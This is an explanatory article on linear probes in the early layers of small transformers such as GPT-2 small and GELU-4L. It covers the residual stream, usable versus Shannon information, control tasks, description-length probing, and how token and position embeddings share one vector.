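# What linear probes reveal about the early layers of small transformers

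## What is the residual stream, and what is a linear probe?

Linear probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out which properties of the input can be recovered from it. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, researchers usually attach probes to the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each piece of the input text and to which every layer adds its output. The early part of the stream seems easier to interpret because the model has added very little to it, and anyone who has the weights can list exactly what went into the vector. It is harder to tell what a probe's success there means for the rest of the model, and the answer depends on how the stream works.

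### One pass through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI described in 2019. It is weak by current standards, but its weights are public, it is small enough to examine in full, and interpretability researchers have used it a great deal. Like the three larger models, it takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Tokens are the units of text that the model works with, such as words, word pieces and punctuation marks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built by starting from single bytes and merging frequent sequences into longer units. Common words have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. In an example from the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to the TransformerLens software library for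 inspecting models of this kind, "tokenized" becomes " token" and "ized". The space before a word is part of its token. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, for example, "Hello" is item 15496 of the vocabulary without a leading space and item 18435 with one. A probe for token identity (which vocabulary item stands at a given position) has to treat these as two unrelated classes, even though a reader would see the same word.

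The model turns each token into a vector by looking up its row in a table, the token embedding, which has 768 numbers for every vocabulary item. That row is the same wherever the token stands, so information about order has to come from elsewhere. GPT-2 has a second table with one learned row for each of the 1,024 positions an input can have, the positional embedding, and the model simply adds the two rows. If E is the first table and P the second, the vector at position i starts out as

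`x(i) = E(token at i) + P(i)`

The residual stream starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, only about 51 million different vectors can occur at this point, and none of them depends on any other token in the text.

Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention block and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only part of the model that moves anything between positions, and in GPT-2 small every attention block consists of 12 heads working in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations, which come down to this for a single head:

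1. From the vector at the current position i, the head computes a query of 64 numbers. From the vector at every position j it computes a key and a value, also of 64 numbers each.
2. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of 64, gives a score for that position. A causal mask leaves out all positions after i, so information can only travel forwards through the text.
3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights A(i,j), which are positive and sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which brings it back to 768 numbers.

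Written as one line, with W_V for the matrix that makes the values and W_O for the output matrix:

`head(i) = W_O · Σ A(i,j) · W_V · x(j), over all j ≤ i`

The model adds the outputs of all 12 heads to the vector at position i. At position 0, the mask allows attention only to position 0, which gets a weight of one. The first attention block cannot add context there, and the vector still depends only on the token at that position.

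The MLP treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, GELU, to each, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The model then adds these to the stream. Because GELU is nonlinear, the MLP can respond to a combination, such as one particular token directly after another, differently from the sum of its responses to each part.

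Before every block, and again after the last one, LayerNorm standardizes a copy of the vector, leaving the stream itself unchanged. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The mean of the stream vector therefore never affects the model's computation, though a probe on the raw vector could in principle detect it. By default, TransformerLens prevents this by adjusting the weights so that the mean is always zero.

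After the last layer, the unembedding matrix (768 by 50,257) converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### A running sum

Each block in this sequence adds to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, bases its account of transformers on this fact. The stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It does no processing of its own but carries information between layers. Ignoring bias terms, the final vector in GPT-2 small is the sum of 158 vectors: one token embedding, one positional embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

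In the first layer the sum is still short. Most code counts layers from 0, so the first attention block and the MLP after it make up layer 0, and there are three natural places to measure:

| Measuring point | Name in code | Vectors in the sum (GPT-2 small) | What the vector can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding sum | `resid_pre_0` | 2 | the current token and its position |
| After the first attention block | `resid_mid_0` | 14 | also all earlier tokens, through the heads |
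| After the first MLP | `resid_post_0` | 15 | the same, with nonlinear combinations |

Papers number layers differently, which makes their results easy to confuse. Ferrando and colleagues count layers from 1. For GPT-2 small, Hugging Face's software returns 13 vectors per token, numbered from 0. Vector 0 is the embedding sum, and vector 1 is the stream after the first MLP. The software returns no vector for the point between attention and MLP. So a result for "layer 1" may concern the first layer or the second, and a result for "layer 0" may concern a point before any layer has acted.

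The second model that matters for early layers is GELU-4L, one of a dozen tiny language models that the researcher Neel Nanda trained for interpretability work. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a GPT-2-style transformer with 4 layers, a 512-dimensional stream and learned positional embeddings. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. It has 8 heads per layer, so its final vector is a sum of only 38 parts. Nanda trained it with a special marker at the start of every text, and according to TransformerLens the model will probably break without it. The marker complicates probing for position, because position 0 always holds the same token and nothing in the data separates "this is the first position" from "this is the marker".

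GELU-4L also differs from GPT-2 in having separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both jobs.

Two properties of the residual stream matter for probing. First, it is narrow relative to the amount of information written to it. A single MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but its output has to fit in 768 dimensions that every other block also uses. Elhage and colleagues compare these dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and expect demand for them to be high. Second, they point out that the stream has no privileged basis. If someone rotated all the vectors, and rotated every matrix that touches them to match, the model would behave as before (LayerNorm complicates this slightly). So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to represent anything by itself. If the model represents a property in some simple way, we should look for it along a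 direction, meaning a weighted combination of all the coordinates.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a search for such directions. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the method for image classifiers, and the form has hardly changed since. Take the vector h at some point in the network and predict the class with

`p = softmax(W h + b)`

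W has one row of weights per class, and b has one number per class. The score for a class is the dot product of h with that class's row, plus that class's number, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A probe that predicts a quantity instead of a class, such as position as a number from 0 to 1,023, has no softmax. It has a single row of weights w and a constant b, and its estimate is `w · h + b`.

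A researcher runs the trained model over a collection of texts, records the vector at the chosen point for every token, and labels each vector with the correct answer for the property being studied. The researcher then trains the probe on part of this data. When the property is a set of classes, training adjusts W and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The training problem is also convex, so the probe cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Two people who start from the same vectors and answers should therefore end with about the same loss, which is not guaranteed for most neural networks.

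The trained probe is then tested on data held back from training. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs may overfit, in which case its score on the training data is uninformative. Probes on language models can be large. A probe for token identity in GPT-2 small needs 50,257 rows of 768 weights, or over 38 million weights, as many as the model's own embedding table. A probe that treats the 1,024 positions as classes needs under 800,000, and one that estimates position as a number needs 768 and a constant. A held-out score also needs a baseline, because always guessing the most frequent token is sometimes right without using the vector at all. A property is linearly decodable at some point in the network if a linear probe predicts it on held-out data better than a stated baseline of this kind.

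The property doesn't have to be related to what the model learned to do. Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the same image classes that their networks had learned, but noted that any other labels would work. With language models, researchers typically place a probe after each layer and compare the scores across layers. *LPASS* (2025), a study of how compressed language models detect software vulnerabilities, describes this set-up and gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of a property to predict.

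Probes and the residual stream fit together unusually well, because both are linear. If h is a sum of vectors, the score that a probe gives to a class is a sum too:

`w · h = w · (token embedding) + w · (positional embedding) + w · (output of each head) + …`

The probe receives only the sum of the parts, so a high score for some property at `resid_post_0` could mean that the embedding supplied all the information or that a head in layer 0 brought it from another position. A researcher who has recorded the parts separately can work out how much each contributed to the score. Ferrando and colleagues apply the same algebra to the model's predictions, splitting each logit into contributions from single components. They also observe that the unembedding is itself a kind of probe, with the vocabulary items as its classes.

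### The layers still to come

The larger difficulty is that an early measurement may be a poor guide to what happens in later layers. A probe at `resid_post_0` in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream before the remaining eleven layers have acted. What a layer has added persists, in the words of Elhage and colleagues, "unless another layer actively deletes it". A later block can delete an earlier contribution by adding its negative, as Janiak and colleagues found some heads in layer 2 of GELU-4L doing to the output of a head in layer 0. It can also write something new along the same directions, so that the old probe gives wrong answers while a newly trained one might still succeed. Later layers may also ignore the property. An accurate probe shows that the vector correlates with the property, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the model uses the property for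 its predictions. Probe accuracy can also understate the information in the vector, since a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover.

Token identity is a case where these possibilities occur together. A probe should easily find it in the embedding sum, because the model has just added the token's embedding to the stream. But the model has to predict the next token, and Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer without any layers could do no better than learn which tokens tend to follow which. GPT-2 small also uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If the current token's embedding reached the unembedding unchanged, it would tend to raise that same token's score as the next token. Something in the twelve layers presumably counteracts this, but a probe on layer 0 cannot show what does so or where.

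## What does a probe's accuracy say about how much information a layer holds?

A linear probe's accuracy at a layer often doesn't measure how much information the layer holds, in the usual technical sense of "information". A vector can completely determine the answer to a question even when a linear probe on it does no better than guessing. A probe can also score well on a property that the model never computed. To interpret a probe's accuracy, we need a definition of information that takes the probe into account, and baselines to compare the accuracy with.

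### Shannon information and usable information

Claude Shannon's definition starts from uncertainty. Let Y be the property to predict and X the vector in the residual stream. The entropy H(Y) is the average of −log₂ p(Y), where p is the frequency of each value. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 3.32 bits for ten equally common digits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who sees X and draws every possible conclusion from it. The mutual information is the difference:

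`I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)`

No real observer draws every possible conclusion. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's definition these carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use, and define

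`H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) over all f in V`

`I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)`

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the right answer when given X, and ∅ means that it gets no input. If V contains every possible function, the second formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only softmax probes, H_V(Y|X) is the cross-entropy of the best probe, converted to bits. H_V(Y|∅) is the entropy of the class frequencies, because a probe with all its weights at zero can match those frequencies through its constants. The usable information is therefore how much the probe's loss falls when it is given the vector. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression, the same definition gives the variance of the target multiplied by R², the share of that variance explained.

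Accuracy is a cruder measure because it ignores how confident the probe is. Suppose a property holds for 10% of tokens, and the vector shows which of two equal-sized groups a token belongs to. The property never holds in the first group and holds for 20% of tokens in the second. The best guess is "no" for both groups, so accuracy stays at 90%, the same as without the vector, but the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.36 bits.

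### A property that no logistic probe can read

The gap between the two definitions can be total. Take two independent fair bits, a and b, and a vector that stores each on its own axis. Their XOR is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The vector determines the XOR, so the Shannon information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no property. A logistic probe, the two-class version of the softmax probe, computes a score `w₁a + w₂b + c` and turns it into a probability:

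| a | b | XOR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | c + w₁ + w₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | c + w₁ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | c + w₂ |

The two scores for XOR = 0 add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two scores for XOR = 1. Both classes therefore have the same average score, whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of the score, so within each class, spreading the scores around their average can only increase it. The probe does best when it gives all four points the same score, one that corresponds to a probability of 50%. The loss is then 1 bit per example, the same as without the vector, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

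A straight line can still classify three of the four points correctly. The rule "answer 1 if a or b is 1" fails only when both are 1, so its accuracy is 75%. But any logistic probe that follows this rule has a loss above 1 bit, because its error at the fourth point outweighs its gains at the other three. A linear probe can therefore reach 75% accuracy on a vector that has zero usable information.

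Adding one neuron lets a linear probe predict XOR. Suppose the neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and its output is stored on a third axis. XOR is now a + b minus twice that output, so a probe with large enough weights can bring its loss as close to zero as we like. The usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1. The Shannon information was already 1 bit and could not increase, because processing a vector cannot add Shannon information about anything (the data processing inequality). Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that processing can increase usable information, since the purpose of representation learning is to learn features that make prediction easier. An MLP in a transformer can do the same as this neuron. When a probe's score jumps between `resid_mid_0` and `resid_post_0`, the MLP has therefore made information already at that position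 easier for the probe to use, without bringing in any from other positions.

Something close to the XOR case occurred in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) compares probes that classify each square from the residual stream. A linear probe for black, white or empty levels off at about 75% accuracy, while a nonlinear one reaches over 98%. But when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reaches over 99%. A disc's color is the XOR of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Empty squares need no such combination and presumably account for much of the 75%. The vectors were the same in both cases, so the first linear probe's lower accuracy was due to the choice of labels rather than missing information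 about the board.

### What depth can do to the current token

In GPT-2 small, the sum of the token and position embeddings can be any of about 51 million vectors. As long as no two of these are equal, the vector determines the token. The Shannon information about the current token therefore starts at its maximum, H(token), and no later layer can increase it.

It could still fall, and we might ask whether it could then come back. The vector at position i receives material from earlier positions through attention, so the data processing inequality does not apply to it directly. The causal mask solves this. Earlier positions never receive anything from token i, so what they hold about it is only what the preceding text predicts. If we hold the preceding text fixed, the vectors at all earlier positions are fixed too, at every layer. The only thing that can still vary is the vector at position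 i, and each layer computes the new one from the old one. Now the inequality does apply:

`I(token i ; x(i) after a layer | earlier tokens) ≤ I(token i ; x(i) before it | earlier tokens)`

Suppose that a probe for the current token does well at layer 0, badly at layer 5 and well again at layer 9. Some of its accuracy at layer 9 could come from context alone, since " Francisco" is a good guess for any token that follows " San". Any accuracy beyond that cannot come from other positions, so the information behind it must also have been in the vector at layer 5, in a form that the linear probe could not read. For that information, the fall and recovery in accuracy reflect a change in how the vector encodes it.

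Nobody knows exactly how well the preceding text predicts a token, and a good language model's accuracy gives only a lower limit. The argument is therefore safest when the probe's accuracy is far above what any language model achieves at next-token prediction. The argument also covers only the current token, because information about the previous token can enter position i through any attention block, and a later block can supply it again after an earlier one has removed it.

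### Different prompts, different vectors

A theorem from 2025 goes further. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard decoder-only transformer almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at their last token. A map with this property is injective. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is as well. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set so thin that a random draw hits it with probability zero.
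2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, the embeddings alone will do. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy over the token where they first differ.
3. Random initial weights therefore miss the set where the prompts collide.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

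The theorem assumes a real-analytic activation function and initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density. It also assumes finitely many steps of gradient descent, on the full data or in batches, with step sizes below 1. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, is real-analytic, but ReLU, max(0, x), is not because it has a corner at zero. People can also build collisions by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

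The proof does not account for rounding in computer arithmetic, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They ran 100,000 prompts through several models, including GPT-2 small, and found no matches among about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's vectors, in 28 seconds on average. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only if the inputs are real tokens. A search over arbitrary input vectors can find one that reproduces the model's output without resembling the original text.

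If every prompt has its own vector at each layer, that vector determines every property of the prompt, such as its third word, its language, or whether it has an even number of letters. The Shannon information about a property Y therefore equals the property's entropy, H(Y), at every layer, so it cannot explain why a probe scores better at one layer than at another. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. That follows from the theorem, but it also follows that a probe's success at one layer does not show that the other layers lack the information.

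Giving each input its own vector does not guarantee that a linear probe can decode the input's properties. The two bits in the XOR example also give each input its own vector, yet a linear probe cannot read their XOR from them. The number of properties a linear probe can read is also limited. By a standard counting result, for 1,538 vectors of 768 numbers each, in general position, a linear probe can reproduce exactly half of all the ways to divide them into two classes. For 10,000 such vectors, the share is practically zero. Distinct vectors may also lie very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between the vectors of two prompts was 0.001, compared with 0.62 in the last layer.

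### What a score has to beat

Since a flexible enough probe can extract almost anything from a lossless vector, a good score needs checking against cheaper explanations.

The simplest baseline always predicts the majority class. Comparing a probe with this baseline shows when a high score only reflects how common that class is. Usable information already includes this correction, because H_V(Y|∅) is the loss of a predictor that uses only the class frequencies.

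Probes on early layers need a stronger baseline, the best prediction from the current token alone. Neighboring tokens are correlated, so a probe for the previous token will often be right even if the vector encodes only the current token. For example, predicting " San" at " Francisco" is usually correct. Part-of-speech probes can also do well without context, since many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. One way to build this baseline is a lookup table with the most frequent label for each token. Another is a linear probe on the embedding sum, but its score can differ from the table's because a linear probe may be unable to recover the right label even though the embedding determines the token. If the score then rises after the first layer but doesn't exceed the lookup table's, the MLP may only have reformatted what the token already implied, without using context.

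For numerical inputs, the equivalent baseline is a linear model on the raw numbers. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports probes on a transformer that computes ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, which is one digit of the number N in base B. The probes could linearly decode intermediate quantities such as B^D, but these quantities are correlated with the inputs. The raw numbers explained some but not all of the probes' success.

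Researchers can also probe an untrained network, to avoid crediting training with something the architecture provides. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, several of the intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable before training. Position can also be decoded from some untrained networks. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, a recurrent architecture older than the transformer. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word embeddings.

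A difference of 0.3 points might suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang explain it differently, with the help of a baseline that they introduced, the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real ones, and trained the probe to predict it. A word keeps its random tag wherever it occurs. Grammar cannot help with this, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity:

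| Vectors | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The MLP probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but memorizes so well that its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but limiting the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6. The comparison between layers matters more for early-layer probing. The first layer has slightly higher accuracy, but the second has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, can more easily recognize the word and use its identity to guess the tag. The same may be true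 of the first layers of GPT-2, where the token's embedding is one of only a few vectors in the sum.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving a word the same random tag in every sentence, when a word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best solution to a control task is pure memorization, so the task hardly resembles the one it is meant to control for. Control tasks are also useless for token identity, because giving each token its own random label only renames the classes and leaves the control task exactly as hard as the real one.

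Researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into the model. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a vector's position. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. All 50 of the study's main probes, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, outperformed the shuffled version.

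The last check is to hold out whole tokens when splitting the data. In a random split, the same tokens appear in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorizing each token's label. On held-out tokens, a probe can't beat chance on a control task, but it should still be able to predict a property that has its own direction. Holding out positions does the same for probes that could otherwise memorize labels by position.

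Number embeddings show how differently two networks can fare on this test. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer and an LSTM, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text. They then probed the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 for the last digit. Each number has one token and one embedding, so every number in the test set was new to the probe. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM. Yet the LSTM's embeddings had the stronger repeating pattern with a period of ten. Fu and colleagues explain how this can happen with a toy embedding on a line:

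`e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)`

The ten last-digit classes always have different averages, which produces the periodic pattern. If numbers with the same last digit sit close together, a linear probe can separate the classes. If each class is spread so widely that the classes interleave, the probe's accuracy drops toward chance. The Shannon information need not have changed, because the number still determines its last digit.

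### How hard the probe has to work

Two layers can end with the same accuracy although the probe learned the task from a hundred examples on one and needed thousands on the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes this effort. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If both also had a probe p, the message would take

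`L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)` bits,

which is the probe's total loss. But Bob has no probe, so the cost of giving him one has to count as well.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to count the bits Alice sends Bob. The variational code adds a penalty that grows as the probe's weights move away from what Bob would have assumed beforehand. The online code sends no weights. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K equally likely classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. A probe that learns from few labels starts saving bits early.

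Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe needs 1 bit per label before it has learned the task and 0.3 bits afterward. If it learns the task after 100 labels, the message takes about 100 + 9,900 × 0.3 = 3,070 bits. If it takes 5,000 labels to learn, the message takes 6,500 bits, though the final accuracy is the same. Random tags for individual words would also give a long message, since the probe has to be trained on each word before it can predict that word's tag. Voita and Titov found message length more stable than ordinary probe accuracy. Message length depends on dataset size, however, because the labels needed for learning are a smaller share of a larger dataset.

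### Digits on a line and digits on a circle

"Linear probe" can refer to different methods, and their accuracy can differ widely on the same layer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B IT, a model with about 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, and tried to read the first digit of its answer from the residual stream at the equals sign. Linear regression, which has one row of weights and rounds its output to a digit, did poorly at every layer. A circular probe, which projects the vector onto a plane and turns the angle into a digit, reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers. Logistic regression, which is also linear, did equally well, so the poor results of linear regression don't show that linear probes in general miss the digit.

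The difference is geometric. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, regression has to project them onto a single line, and on any line some digits that are far apart in value land close together. Logistic regression has a separate direction for each digit. It can pick out all ten because each digit lies further from the center along its own direction than any other digit does.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether their probes read the correct sum or did the addition themselves. At layer 5, MLP probes recovered the digits of both input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. The two numbers determine the sum, yet probes for its first digit only became accurate much deeper in the network. So the probes were probably not adding, and the layers in between had raised the usable information about the sum. This evidence is not conclusive, since 560 training examples may be too few for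 a probe to learn addition.

Smaller models can store digits in formats other than a circle. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained four-layer transformers with 3.4 million parameters on three-digit addition. They probed the residual stream at the equals sign after each layer with linear (softmax), circular and MLP probes. In models that read and write each number as a single token, the circular probes failed to recover the digits of the result, although the models got 85% of the sums right. Linear probes partly recovered the digits, and MLP probes recovered the units digit much better. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models do not store digits on a circle, and suspect that part of the code is nonlinear. A circular probe's failure is therefore evidence only against a circular format.

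Other models in the study write the result one digit at a time, units first. At the equals sign, linear probes could read the units digit, but their accuracy for the tens and hundreds stayed close to the 10% expected by chance. Baeumel and colleagues caution that this does not show the information is absent. The injectivity theorem cannot settle the question here, because the models use ReLU. When the models instead had to write the hundreds first, which depend on any carry from the tens, linear probes in the last layer read the tens digit more accurately. Compared with the digit in the same output position in the units-first task, accuracy rose from 11% to 29% in models that read single digits, and from 12% to 69% in models that read whole numbers.

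## How do token identity and position share one vector before the first layer?

Before the first layer, the residual stream in GPT-2 small holds the sum h = e + p, where e is the token's row in the token embedding table and p is the position's row in the position embedding table. A probe receives only h, and has to identify the token without knowing p, or the position without knowing e. A sum usually doesn't determine its terms, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5. Whether a probe can recover the token or position here depends on how the two sets of vectors lie relative to each other, which anyone with the weights can check directly.

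### Looking up the nearest embedding

The simplest way to read the token from h needs no training: compare h with every row of the token embedding table and pick the closest. This looks more like a search than a linear probe, but the two are the same thing. For vocabulary item v with embedding e_v, the squared distance is

`|h − e_v|² = |h|² − 2 h·e_v + |e_v|²`

The first term is the same for every v, so it has no effect on which row is closest. If we drop it and divide the rest by −2, the closest row is the one with the highest score

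`s(v) = e_v·h − |e_v|²/2`

This is a linear probe whose weights for item v are e_v and whose constant is −|e_v|²/2. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) derives the same formula with both terms twice as large. The doubling raises the softmax probability of the top-scoring item but doesn't change which item scores highest.

The constant corrects for differences in vector length. GPT-2's unembedding matrix has the same weights but no constants. If we apply it directly to the token embeddings, the highest score is nearly always for the correct token, but sometimes a longer vector that points in almost the same direction scores higher. In some of these cases, the longer vector belongs to the same word without its leading space. With the constant, and without any positional embedding, lookup fails only if two tokens have identical rows.

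### When the position changes the answer

Suppose the true token is v and u is a rival. With h = e_v + p, the difference between their scores is

`s(v) − s(u) = (e_v + p)·(e_v − e_u) − |e_v|²/2 + |e_u|²/2`

The terms without p add up to half the squared distance between the two embeddings, so

`s(v) − s(u) = |e_u − e_v|²/2 − p·(e_u − e_v)`

and the true token stays ahead exactly when

`p·(e_u − e_v) < |e_u − e_v|²/2`

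Dividing both sides by the distance between the embeddings gives a geometric version. The part of p that points from the true token towards the rival has to be shorter than half that distance. The rest of p can be any length.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with e_a = (1, 0) and e_b = (0, 1), and b is the true token. Then e_a − e_b = (1, −1), and half its squared length is 1.

| p | h | p·(e_a − e_b) | Score of a | Score of b | Reading |
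|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.3) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | b, correct |
| (0.8, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | a, wrong |
| (0, 0, 5), on a third axis | (0, 1, 5) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | b, correct |

The third positional embedding is more than five times as long as the second, but the scores are the same as with no position.

These errors are systematic. At the position with p = (0.8, −0.4), the lookup mistakes b for a but never a for b, because when the token is a, the scores are 1.3 for a and −0.9 for b. In a real vocabulary, the true token has to score higher than 50,256 others. Those closest to it are the most likely to cause errors, because halving the distance in the same direction halves the left side of the condition but cuts the right side to a quarter.

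### How a trained probe learns to ignore position

A trained probe can use weights other than the embeddings. In the example, both positional embeddings are multiples of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2). The dot product of (1, 2) with h is therefore 1 for token a and 2 for token b in either position. A probe that answers "b" when this dot product is above 1.5 gets every case right, including the one where lookup fails.

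Training can find this direction even though nothing marks which part of the vector is positional. The data contain the same token at many positions, always with the same label. Any weight along (2, −1) makes the scores vary with position while the label stays the same, which tends to raise the loss.

The same idea works in 768 dimensions. Let Π be the projection that removes every direction the positional embeddings occupy. A probe with weights Πe_v and constants −|Πe_v|²/2 finds the nearest token embedding in the remaining dimensions. It identifies every token correctly at every position, provided that no two token embeddings become identical after the projection. If the positional embeddings lie mostly, but not entirely, in a small subspace, the part outside it still has to satisfy the inequality, but that part is much smaller than the full p.

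A probe can ignore position completely only if the tokens differ along a direction perpendicular to the positional embeddings. If the positional embeddings in the example were multiples of (1, −1), the only perpendicular direction would be (1, 1), which gives 1 for both tokens. The probe would then have to read the token along a direction that position also affects, and it could succeed only if the positional embeddings varied little enough. The training data also has to cover enough positions, because a probe trained only on the openings of texts may still rely on directions along which the positional embeddings start to vary later.

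### Positions on a helix

GPT-2 small is a favorable case because three dimensions, out of a possible 768, account for 90% of the variance in its 1,024 positional embeddings. Yedidia found this in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Plotted in those three dimensions, the positions form a helix, with early positions at one end and late ones at the other.

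A helix combines movement along a straight line with movement around a circle. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) identifies both in GPT-2's learned position embeddings, as a linear and a sinusoidal component. A simple regression relies on the linear component, because a weight vector along the helix's axis gives a number that rises steadily with position.

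Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, took the first 512 rows of each model's positional table, trained a linear regression to predict each row's position, and tested it on held-out rows. The average error for GPT-2 was 1.03 positions, compared with 128 for always guessing the middle. The error was 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT, which both read text in both directions. Nonlinear predictors overfitted and did worse on the held-out rows.

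This result applies to the position embedding p alone. The full vector h also includes the token embedding e, so the probe's estimate becomes `w·p + w·e + b`, and each token shifts it by w·e. A good position probe therefore needs weights for which w·e is nearly the same for all tokens.

Reading the exact position is a harder problem than estimating it. If we treat each position as a class and look up the nearest positional embedding, the earlier condition applies with the roles reversed:

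`e·(p_u − p_v) < |p_u − p_v|²/2`

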